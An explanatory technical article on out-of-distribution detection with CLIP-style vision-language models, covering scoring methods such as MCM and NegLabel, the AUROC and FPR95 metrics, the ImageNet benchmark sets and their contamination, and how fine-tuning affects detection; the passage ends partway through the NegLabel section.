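# Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Style Models, and When Fine-Tuning Helps or Hurts It

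## What out-of-distribution detection asks of a model like CLIP

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing when an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes, so that the classifier can abstain instead of returning a wrong label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and give autonomous driving as a typical use, where a car should hand control back to the driver when it meets an object unlike anything in its training data. Research has since moved towards vision-language models, which relate images to text, especially CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021.

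A pet-breed classifier built on CLIP takes a list of names from its user, such as beagle, boxer and Bengal cat, and gives each photograph the name that fits best. Even a photograph of a sparrow gets a name from the list, because the classifier has no other possible output. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same failure with a tree labelled as a bird. To abstain, the classifier must compute a score for every image and give no label when the score falls below a cut-off.

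### How CLIP compares an image with a class name

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It projects both kinds of embedding into a shared space and scales each to length one, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

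Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. In a batch of $B$ pairs, each image has one text that belongs to it and $B-1$ that do not. Write $a_{kj}$ for the cosine similarity between the $k$-th image and the $j$-th text, divided by a temperature $\tau$, so that $a_{kk}$ belongs to a true pair. The loss is then

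$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_{kk}}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_{kj}}} + \log\frac{e^{a_{kk}}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_{jk}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $k$ out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for text $k$ out of all the images. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both directions. Training raises the similarity of true pairs relative to false ones. It only compares images with texts, never two images or two texts, and image and text embeddings end up in different regions of the sphere (the modality gap).

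The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. At that cap, a difference of 0.03 between two cosine similarities makes one probability $e^{3}$, or about 20, times the other.

Classification works the same way, with class names in place of captions. The user puts each name into a short phrase, the text encoder embeds the phrases once, and each new image is assigned to the class whose phrase embedding is closest to its own. For pets, Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet", because "boxer" alone could also mean an athlete. The embedded phrases act as the weights of a linear classifier, and the method is called zero-shot because this classifier needs no training on pet photographs. The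 best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The same arithmetic explains why the sparrow gets through. Suppose there are only two classes, and a real Bengal cat has similarity 0.31 to "Bengal" and 0.28 to "beagle", while the sparrow has 0.21 and 0.18 (these figures are invented). The softmax, which turns similarities into probabilities that add up to one, gives both images a 95% probability of being a Bengal at the capped temperature. It depends only on the gap between the two similarities, so the result doesn't reflect how poorly the sparrow fits both names. To tell the two photographs apart, a detector has to use a number that differs between them.

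### Which images count as out-of-distribution

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, define an image as in-distribution (ID) for CLIP if it belongs to one of the classes the user has named and OOD if it belongs to none, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. They argue that the older definition, under which an image was OOD if it came from a different distribution than the training data, does not carry over to CLIP because its pretraining data was so broad. Sparrows, for example, very probably appear among its 400 million captioned images. The sparrow is OOD for the pet classifier only because the user left "sparrow" off the list, and the same photograph would become ID if the user added it.

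An image can also be unusual in ways unrelated to its class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day. For this system, a bicycle is a semantic shift because its class is new, while a car at night is a covariate shift because it looks different but belongs to the same class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the relation between image and label fixed, and semantic shift as having no labels shared between training and test data.

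The two shifts call for opposite responses. The classifier should reject the bicycle, which is OOD detection, but still recognise the car at night, which the literature calls OOD generalisation. The similar names often cause confusion. The two abilities can also conflict, since a detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar will reject a beagle photographed in the dark. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, and that their performance fell markedly once the test included known classes under changed conditions.

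Studies disagree on whether covariate-shifted images count as ID or OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes some studies that count them all as ID, others that count them all as OOD, and a more recent group that decides case by case, in one proposal by using the model's own predictions. Yang and colleagues accept that a medical classifier may reasonably reject any image that departs from its training data, but they describe semantic shift as the mainstream concern, and the CLIP definition above is also based on semantic shift. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same criterion even for data from a sequence of changing environments, where the model must keep labelling ID images and rejecting new classes.

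### A score, a threshold and two ways to measure them

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, which should be high for ID images and low for OOD images, and a threshold $\lambda$. The classifier labels an image if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and abstains otherwise. Ming and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, scores at or above it. This requires no OOD images, which is convenient because nobody can collect examples of everything a deployed system might encounter.

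The two most common metrics for OOD detection are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Ming and colleagues tested CLIP without additional training, using pet breeds as the ID classes and four other image collections as OOD, and measured an average AUROC of 99.62% and an FPR95 of 1.70%. Detection was harder with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, where the figures were 94.48% and 32.58%.

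A small invented example shows how the calculation goes. Two detectors score the same ten images, five of them ID and five OOD.

| | Scores of ID images | Scores of OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 | 84% | 80% |
| Detector B | 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 68% | 40% |

AUROC is the share of the 25 possible ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Under detector A, four ID images score higher than all five OOD images and the fifth scores higher than one, so AUROC is 21 of 25, or 84%. Under detector B, the top ID image scores higher than all five OOD images and the other four score higher than three each, so AUROC is 17 of 25, or 68%.

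The FPR95 threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold is the lowest ID score. For A that is 0.30, and four of the five OOD images score above it. For B it is 0.55, and two score above it. A is better on AUROC, and B is better on FPR95. The rankings differ because of one awkward pet photograph, which A ranks wrongly in only four of the 25 pairs but which also sets A's threshold. If the user could tolerate rejecting one pet in five, A could raise its threshold to 0.75 and accept no OOD images, while B would still accept two.

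FPR95 also depends on which class counts as "positive". Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID images as positive and others OOD images, so "FPR95" names a different quantity in each. Under the second convention, it is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. On the ten images above, that gives 20% for A and 80% for B, which reverses the ranking in the table, while each detector's AUROC does not change. Ming and colleagues treat ID images as positive when they report FPR95 for CLIP.

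AUROC and FPR95 usually agree. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical tables, reports that methods with a high AUROC mostly have a low FPR95, though it also found two methods with similar AUROC and clearly different error rates at the 95% threshold. The metrics can also disagree for CLIP. In *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, Kim and Hwang (2025) compared the pretrained model with one whose two encoders they had fine-tuned by a method called FLYP, using the same score for both. Averaged over four OOD sets, fine-tuning worsened AUROC slightly, from 93.78% to 93.57%, but improved FPR95 from 27.97% to 26.39%. Kim and Hwang conclude from the AUROC that this kind of fine-tuning hurt, although judged by FPR95 alone it helped a little.

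A good average can also conceal a threshold that works poorly on some OOD sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the ODIN score and one threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The detector missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD set, 11.4% in a second and 50.9% in a third, which contained images of street numbers. They recommend setting a single threshold on ID data, or on separate OOD data not used in the final test, and keeping it for every test set.

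### What training can change

There are several ways to adapt CLIP to a task, and they differ in how much of the model they touch. From least to most:

- Nothing changes: the pretrained model works from class names alone.
- Prompts: training adjusts a few context vectors placed around each class name, as in the method CoOp, and leaves both encoders frozen.
- Adapters: features of a few labelled images supply a second similarity beside the one with the text, and in some versions, such as Tip-Adapter-F, training adjusts those features too.
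- A linear classifier: a new layer on top of the frozen image encoder takes over from the text encoder.
- The image encoder: training updates the encoder along with that new layer.
- Both encoders: training updates the image and text encoders together, in FLYP with CLIP's own contrastive loss.

Prompts and adapters are usually trained on very little data. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) trains both on 16 images per class by default. A linear classifier or a fine-tuned image encoder drops the text encoder, so a detector must compute its score from the classifier's outputs or the image features, without comparing images to class names.

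Differences in the amount of training data make the methods on this list harder to compare. Kim and Hwang trained prompts on 16 images per class but fine-tuned the encoders on the entire ImageNet-1k training set, so a difference in results between those two groups may come from the method or from the extra images.

### Why accuracy belongs beside detection

Detection should not harm the classification of ID images, a condition that Yang and colleagues include in their definition of the task. Rejecting sparrows is of little use if the classifier then confuses beagles with boxers. ID accuracy measures classification as the share of ID images that get the right label.

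In Kim and Hwang's experiments on ImageNet-1k, classification accuracy on ID images varied a great deal. The pretrained model, a mid-sized version called CLIP-B/16, reached 66.60%. Prompt learning with CoOp reached 71.95%, a linear classifier 79.22%, full fine-tuning of the image encoder 81.44% and FLYP 82.58%. The models ranked differently on detection. The pretrained model had an average AUROC of 93.78% with the better of its two text-based scores, while the fine-tuned image encoder had 90.40% with the best of the three scores they tried on it. Detection results alone would favour the model that mislabels a third of the ID images, and Kim and Hwang complain that work on zero-shot detection often overlooks this.

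At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a classifier with 66.60% accuracy accepts and correctly labels between 61.6% and 66.6% of all ID images, depending on how many of the rejected 5% it would have labeled correctly. For FLYP, the range is 77.6% to 82.6%. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this difference because they depend only on whether images are accepted, not on the labels they receive.

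Neither ID accuracy nor detection performance can be inferred from the other. Wang and colleagues found that on small datasets detection improved as ID accuracy rose, but on large ones it got worse. When they added CLIP, the version with a linear classifier followed the trend of the other models, but the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions did not. A few studies combine the two measurements, for example by reporting how many ID images the classifier gets right at a fixed rate of false acceptances. CLIP papers mostly report them separately. Ming and Li, like Kim and Hwang, list ID accuracy alongside AUROC and FPR95.

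## The ImageNet test sets and what each one measures

A detector's AUROC and FPR95 depend on which OOD images it is tested on. Most work on OOD detection with CLIP uses the ImageNet-1k classes as ID and takes its OOD images from a few other datasets. These datasets differ from ImageNet in more than their classes, and some of their images actually show ImageNet classes.

### The MOS benchmark

Rui Huang and Yixuan Li assembled the MOS benchmark in 2021 and named it after their detection method. Its ID data is the ImageNet-1k validation set of 50,000 photographs. Its OOD data comes from four sources: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN, environments such as lagoons and hayfields from Places, and patterned surfaces and objects from Textures.

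Miyai and colleagues point out that these classes are very different from ImageNet's, which may make the test easy. *ImageNet-OOD* adds that iNaturalist, SUN and Textures each come from a narrow domain. A detector that could only tell landscapes from close-ups of objects would probably do quite well on SUN and Places.

Kim and Hwang average the four results with equal weight, which also hides large differences between the test sets. Zero-shot CLIP with negative labels has an average FPR95 of 27.97%, but its FPR95 is 2.30% on iNaturalist and 46.49% on Textures.

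### OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps iNaturalist and Textures, drops SUN and Places, and sorts the OOD sets into two groups. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is a varied collection of photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. The near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). SSB-hard's classes come from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k, and were chosen by their distance from the ID classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree.

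For small datasets, Zhang and colleagues divided the OOD sets into "near" and "far" by content. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they instead labeled the sets that existing detectors found hard as near. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet near-OOD partly because those sets were chosen for being hard.

The benchmark also reserves data for tuning, because earlier papers had often tuned their detectors on the test images. It sets aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and 5,000 of the ImageNet validation images, which leaves 45,000 ImageNet images for the test. Kim and Hwang report an OpenImage-O test set of 1,763 images, although the full collection has 17,632, so they may have tested on the part meant for tuning.

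### OOD images that show ID objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, searched 400 random images from each common OOD set for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted an image as ID if such an object appeared anywhere in it, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. The table gives their results for the sets in the two benchmarks.

| Test set | Contents | Images | Share showing an ID object |
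|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | scenes | 10,000 | not checked |
| Places | 50 kinds of environment | 9,822 | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| SSB-hard | 980 classes from ImageNet-21k | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 64 classes | 5,879 | none, by design |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 17,632 | 4.9% |

Some of the overlap is visible in the labels. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k a class "hay", while Textures has "honeycombed" and ImageNet-1k "honeycomb". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. In incidental contamination, an individual photograph happens to contain an ID object, such as a zebra in a "striped" image or a plate in a picture of a table knife. Removing suspect classes fixes only the first kind. After an earlier group dropped four overlapping classes from Textures, 20.0% of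 the remaining images still showed ID objects. These counts contradict Kim and Hwang's description of the MOS sets as having no overlap with ImageNet-1k.

Hidden ID objects distort comparisons between detectors and tend to hurt the better ones. For example, one photograph shows a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, with enough confidence to accept the image, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it, which the benchmark counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for a simple baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), and by 26.3 points for a stronger detector. MSP is the classifier's confidence in its top class.

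The usual figures for Places are surprising given how many of its images contain ID objects. A perfect detector would reject every truly OOD image and treat the 59.5% with ID objects like any other ID images, accepting 95% of them. Its FPR95 would therefore be 56.5%, and its AUROC would be about 70%. Kim and Hwang measured an FPR95 of 39.85% and an AUROC of 90.98% for zero-shot CLIP with negative labels. If the sample of 400 is representative, this detector rejects at least a third of the Places images that contain an ID object. Its score must also depend on something other than the presence of an ID object, perhaps the scene as a whole. That may be sensible, since a bale of hay at the edge of a field is not the main subject of the photograph. But it means that a lower FPR95 on Places does not always reflect better recognition of unknown classes.

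There is a similar doubt about SSB-hard. It counts as near-OOD because detectors do badly on it, but about two fifths of its images contain ID objects, so some of that difficulty is probably spurious.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid the problem. They took candidate classes from existing collections and the web, researched each one, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed a network's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They interpreted the ID classes broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is a keyword of one ImageNet class, even though that class's Latin name covers only the Bornean species.

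Because of this care, NINCO is small, and Bitterwolf and colleagues picked its classes by hand to be varied and challenging. An average over NINCO therefore doesn't estimate how often a deployed system would fail. They recommend publishing the result for each class, since the results differ widely. Their best detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it mistook for bagels.

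"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" supplies 17 sets of synthetic images, such as the plain black or white frames a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in that set as in-distribution. Several detectors that did well on natural photographs failed on plain colours.

### When the photographs differ as well as the classes

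If the OOD images come from a different source than the in-distribution images, a detector could separate the two sets by framing, resolution or style instead of by class, even when the labels are clean. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a test set of the same name that tries to keep these differences small by taking all its images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1k.

Starting from the classes of ImageNet-21k, the researchers removed:

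- every ImageNet-1k class, along with the broader and narrower terms for it in WordNet;
- all organisms, because the tree mixes biological and everyday categories ("herbivore" does not stand above "cattle", for instance);
- classes that share a broad category with the ID classes, since a network trained on dogs and vehicles may really have learned "animal" against "vehicle", and a cat would then be an unusual animal more than a new class;
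- classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin.

The last step was 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a 6-hour check for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animals or plants, so it cannot be used to test how a detector handles an unfamiliar dog breed, even though 116 of the ImageNet-1k classes are dogs.

Newer detection methods had almost no advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The researchers tested nine methods on 13 networks. On OpenImage-O, the best method, ASH-B, beat MSP by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points worse than MSP, and no method beat MSP by as much as one point. The researchers conclude that the methods are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

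Two further experiments support them. The first used a photograph of an ostrich. After zooming in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but its rank under a detection score called ViM dropped from above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images to above 61.6%. The second experiment applied the scores to networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. Detection should then be at chance, and on ImageNet-OOD it was, but the scores still marked blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

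All 13 networks were convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, so the exact figures do not carry over to CLIP. The confound still applies to CLIP, because the MOS and OpenOOD sets combine both kinds of shift regardless of the model tested.

### Splits inside ImageNet

Another way to avoid differences between datasets is to treat some ImageNet-1k classes as ID and others as OOD, so that both come from the same collection. Researchers in open-set recognition, a closely related field, had long split small datasets this way. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) does the same for ImageNet with three protocols based on WordNet. Each protocol has known classes, unknown classes that appear only in the test, and "negative" classes, which a method may use in training to learn to reject unknown inputs. There are 50 test images per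 class.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs (5,800) | 67 other four-legged animals (3,350) | 166 non-animals (8,300) |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs (1,500) | 31 other hunting dogs (1,550) | 55 other four-legged animals (2,750) |
| P3 | 151 mixed (7,550) | 97 mixed (4,850) | 164 mixed (8,200) |

In P1, the known classes are dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart but easy to distinguish from unknown classes such as furniture. P3 has more varied known classes that are easier to classify, but its unknown classes are harder to reject because they come from the same branches of the ImageNet class hierarchy. P2 lies between the two, with furry animals among both the known and unknown classes.

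The first two protocols are too easy for CLIP. Kim and Hwang measured a zero-shot AUROC of 99.96% on P1 and 99.42% on P2, which leaves almost no room to see the effect of training. They therefore made harder versions, P1′ to P3′, by counting the negative classes as OOD along with the unknown ones. In P2′, the detector has to accept half of the hunting dogs and reject the other half.

For these splits, they chose training settings by FPR95 on validation images of the known and negative classes. These images differ from the test images, but the negative classes are the same, and they supply between 29% and 37% of the OOD test images. A user who doesn't know which OOD classes will appear could not tune a detector this way.

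*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImageNet-X, a split intended to have more classes and to guarantee that ID and OOD are close. It groups the 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes from WordNet, divides the classes of each parent into two halves, and balances the halves to get 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with 25,000 test images each. For example, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees is OOD. But with 1,000 classes under 558 parents, at least 116 parents must have only one class, which has no sibling on the other side, so the split doesn't guarantee closeness for those classes.

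Splitting by label also leaves some contamination, because a photograph labeled with an OOD class can have an ID object in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this even in ImageNet-21k classes whose labels do not overlap with ImageNet-1k.

Noda and colleagues then reintroduce covariate shift in a controlled way. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same division of labels to three variants of ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample; ImageNet-R, which varies the style; and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise. "FS" stands for full-spectrum, the setting in which a detector should accept known classes under changed conditions. OpenOOD v1.5 also has a full-spectrum test, but it adds altered images only to the ID side. ImageNet-FS-X adds them to both the ID and OOD sides, so a detector can't separate the two by style alone.

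Wilds-FS-X applies this design to wildlife photographs and satellite images. Its first part, iWildCam, contains photographs from camera traps, and the covariate shift is a change of camera location. Of its 182 labels, 91 randomly chosen animals are ID, while the other 90 animals and a class for pictures with no animal are OOD. The second part, FMoW, contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, 31 of them ID, and the covariate shift is a change in the year the image was taken. Because the ID classes were chosen at random, Wilds-FS-X does not control how similar the ID and OOD classes are, unlike ImageNet-X. The wildlife photographs are also unfamiliar to CLIP, which without further training labelled only 7.63% of the ID animals correctly at the familiar camera locations. A poor detection score on iWildCam may therefore mean that the model barely recognizes the ID classes,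 rather than that it is bad at rejecting OOD ones.

### Can a class that CLIP has seen be OOD?

CLIP has very probably seen doughnuts, lagoons and most other things in these test sets during training. They still count as OOD because they aren't on the user's list of class names, which is all that matters. The tests therefore measure how well the model distinguishes things on that list from things that aren't, and provide little evidence of how it handles objects it has never seen.

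CLIP's pretraining data surely overlaps with the OOD test classes, which is in some tension with the rules for other detectors. For methods that train on additional OOD images, Zhang and colleagues require that the OOD training classes differ from the OOD test classes. The first version of OpenOOD allowed an overlap, which in their view turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. CLIP's case is different because, although a caption may name a doughnut, nothing in its training marks doughnuts as something to reject.

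The available evidence suggests that earlier exposure helps less than one might fear. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared networks with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining and found that pretraining did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k. For example, a network trained to classify ImageNet-21k labeled 92% of the fur seal images as fur seals, but the best detector for the 1,000 classes accepted nearly all of them as ID, even though it was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

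Those networks learned from labelled images and have no text encoder, so the result is only indirect evidence about CLIP. A detector that compares images with negative labels explicitly uses what CLIP has learned about other classes. Kim and Hwang take their negative labels from WordNet, which also supplied the class names of ImageNet-21k, and hence those of SSB-hard. The pool of candidate words therefore contains names of OOD test classes. The definition allows this, since anyone can use WordNet. But a high score obtained this way is weak evidence that the detector will work on objects missing from WordNet or from CLIP's training data.

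### The set-up of Kim and Hwang's comparison

Few studies evaluate all the main ways of adapting CLIP on the same test sets. Kim and Hwang do so on both MOS and OpenOOD v1.5, comparing four families of methods that all start from the same pretrained CLIP-B/16.

| Family | Methods | ImageNet training images | Detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | pretrained CLIP; CLIPN, which adds a text encoder for negative prompts | none | MCM, NegLabel; CLIPN's own |
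| Prompt learning | CoOp, LoCoOp | 16 per class | MCM, NegLabel |
| Image-only fine-tuning | linear classifier; full fine-tuning; the first followed by the second | all | MSP, ODIN, Energy |
| Two-encoder fine-tuning | FLYP, m²-mix, CMA | all | MCM, NegLabel |

CMA is Kim and Hwang's own method. MSP, ODIN and Energy use a classifier's outputs. MCM uses only the ID class names, while NegLabel also uses 10,000 negative labels. In the zero-shot tests, Kim and Hwang used the prompt "a photo of a [label]" for MCM and "The nice [label]" for NegLabel, so the gap between their results includes the effect of the prompt.

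Prompt learning used 16,000 training images, while fine-tuning used about 1.2 million. Kim and Hwang checked how much this difference matters by training the prompts on more images. CoOp's ID accuracy rose by about two points at most, to 74.07% at 1,024 shots, still five points below a linear classifier. Extra data therefore accounts for only a small part of the accuracy gap between prompt learning and fine-tuning.

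For the fine-tuned models, Kim and Hwang tried several learning rates and other settings and kept the version with the highest ID accuracy. They reasoned that a real user has no OOD images to tune on. The results therefore show how well models tuned for classification detect OOD images, and other settings might have detected them better. Kim and Hwang checked this for one setting of CMA, the weight of its additional loss term, and found that the value with the highest ID accuracy also gave the best average AUROC and FPR95 with NegLabel. They report no such check for the methods they compare CMA with.

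The paper lists an average AUROC of 69.74% for zero-shot MCM on the near-OOD sets, but its supplement lists 66.97%, so a difference of two or three points from that baseline is weak evidence that a method is better or worse.

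## Detection without training, from class names and negative labels

The simplest detectors for CLIP leave the model unchanged and compute a score from the similarities it already produces. They are the baselines that a fine-tuned model has to beat. Two of them, MCM and NegLabel, appear throughout the literature.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues compare a test image with the ID names in the same way as zero-shot classification does. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the $i$-th of $K$ names, the maximum concept matching (MCM) score is

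$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This is the probability that CLIP gives to its top class, except that the temperature $\tau$ can be chosen freely. CLIP's own temperature cannot go below 0.01, while Ming and colleagues use 1 in most experiments. The table shows the effect of $\tau$ on four invented images and three class names.

| Image | Similarities | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
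|---|---|---|---|
| A: fits one name well | 0.31, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| B: fits no name well | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.337 | 0.665 |
| C: fits two similar names well | 0.31, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.349 | 0.731 |
| D: fits no name well, but one slightly better | 0.24, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.341 | 0.936 |

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Both temperatures put A above B, so they do equally well on that pair, even though the low temperature pulls the scores much further apart. They order C and D differently. C could be a beagle that also looks like another hound, and D an OOD photograph that happens to match one class name better than the others. At a temperature of 1, C correctly scores higher, but at 0.01 D does, so any threshold that accepts the beagle also accepts the OOD image.

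At a low temperature the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best name and its closest rivals. At a high temperature the exponentials are nearly linear, and the score becomes

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity to all the names. The detector then asks how far the best name stands out from the average, and one close rival hardly matters. That suits ImageNet-1k, where the many dog breeds give a lot of ID photographs a close runner-up.

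Ming and colleagues recommend a temperature they call moderate, though it is high compared with CLIP's own. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, a softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with using the highest similarity directly. Raising the temperature to 10 gave similar results, as the approximation would suggest, because once the exponentials are nearly linear, a higher temperature compresses the scores without reordering them.

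They also prove a guarantee. It assumes that OOD images have similar cosine similarities to all ID names, so that the second-highest similarity $s_{(2)}$ exceeds the average over all names but the top one by less than some small $\delta$. Let $\lambda$ be the detection threshold with the softmax and $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ the threshold without it. The false positive rate with the softmax is then no higher than without it whenever $\tau$ exceeds

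$$T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\left(\lambda^{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)}\right)}{K\lambda-1}$$

For the 100-class experiment, they read off $\lambda^{\text{wo}}\approx0.26$, $\delta\approx0.03$, $s_{(2)}\approx0.23$ and $\lambda\approx0.011$, which gives $T\approx0.65$, below 1. This result is sensitive to rounding in $\lambda$ because the denominator is a small difference. A threshold of $\lambda=0.0106$, which also rounds to 0.011, would give $T\approx1.05$. The theorem also only compares using the softmax with omitting it, so it doesn't identify the best temperature. The measured results are better evidence for the softmax than the theorem is.

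Those results depend on the task. On ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 42.74% for MCM and 69.08% for the highest similarity without a softmax. With pet breeds as the ID classes, MCM did worse, at 1.70% against 0.14% without the softmax, probably because the softmax removes information about the overall level of fit. The Bengal cat (0.31 and 0.28) and the sparrow (0.21 and 0.18) from the earlier example tie under MCM at every temperature. The overall level is useful when the ID classes are narrow and the OOD images are scenes or plants. With 1,000 varied names, nearly every image fits some name moderately well, so how far the best match stands out from the average is more informative.

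Two simple changes improve MCM without training. Switching to the larger CLIP-L/14 model lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k to 38.17%, and averaging the text embeddings of five different phrases for each class lowered it further to 35.23%. Five phrases worked slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet.

### Image patches and a "no" encoder

MCM compares the class names with one embedding of the whole photograph, which may represent a small object poorly. GL-MCM ("global" and "local") also compares the names with embeddings of image patches and combines the two results, so a small dog in the corner of a street scene can raise the score. This is an improvement only if the user wants to accept such an image as ID, a choice that also arose for the Places photograph containing a bale of hay.

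CLIPN adds a second text encoder trained to represent negation. For each class, this encoder produces a "no" text embedding meant to express that the class is absent, and the detector compares the image with both the ordinary text and the "no" text. CLIPN counts as a zero-shot method, but the additional encoder had to be trained on data other than ImageNet. Kim and Hwang found that CLIPN outperformed MCM on the MOS benchmark, with an average FPR95 of 31.10% compared with 43.63%.

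### Mining negative labels

In 2024, Xue Jiang and colleagues introduced NegLabel, which addresses the weakness of comparing an image only with ID names. If an image of a sparrow fits "Bengal" and "beagle" poorly, a few words unrelated to the ID names may well fit it better, even if "sparrow" isn't among them. The detector can use that as evidence that the image is out-of-distribution.

The method first has to find such words. Its mining step takes a large vocabulary, usually WordNet, and goes through it as follows:

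1. The text encoder embeds every ID name and every candidate word, each inside a short phrase.
2. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the cosine similarity to every ID name and reverses the sign, so that larger values mean greater distance.
3. It takes the 5th percentile of these distances as the candidate's distance from the ID classes as a whole.
4. It keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances.

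Using the 5th percentile of a candidate's distances to the ID names, rather than the minimum, keeps a single accidental resemblance from counting against the candidate. With 1,000 ID names, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name, so the algorithm ignores how close the nearest 49 or so are. It would still reject an unlisted dog breed, which would resemble more than a hundred ImageNet names, but it could accept a near-synonym of an isolated class such as "triceratops" as a negative label.

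The score is the share of an image's exponentiated similarity that goes to ID names. With $C$ ID names $t_k$, $M$ negative labels $\tilde{t}_k$ and an image embedding $i$, it is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{i\cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{i\cdot t_k/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{i\cdot\tilde{t}_k/\tau}}$$

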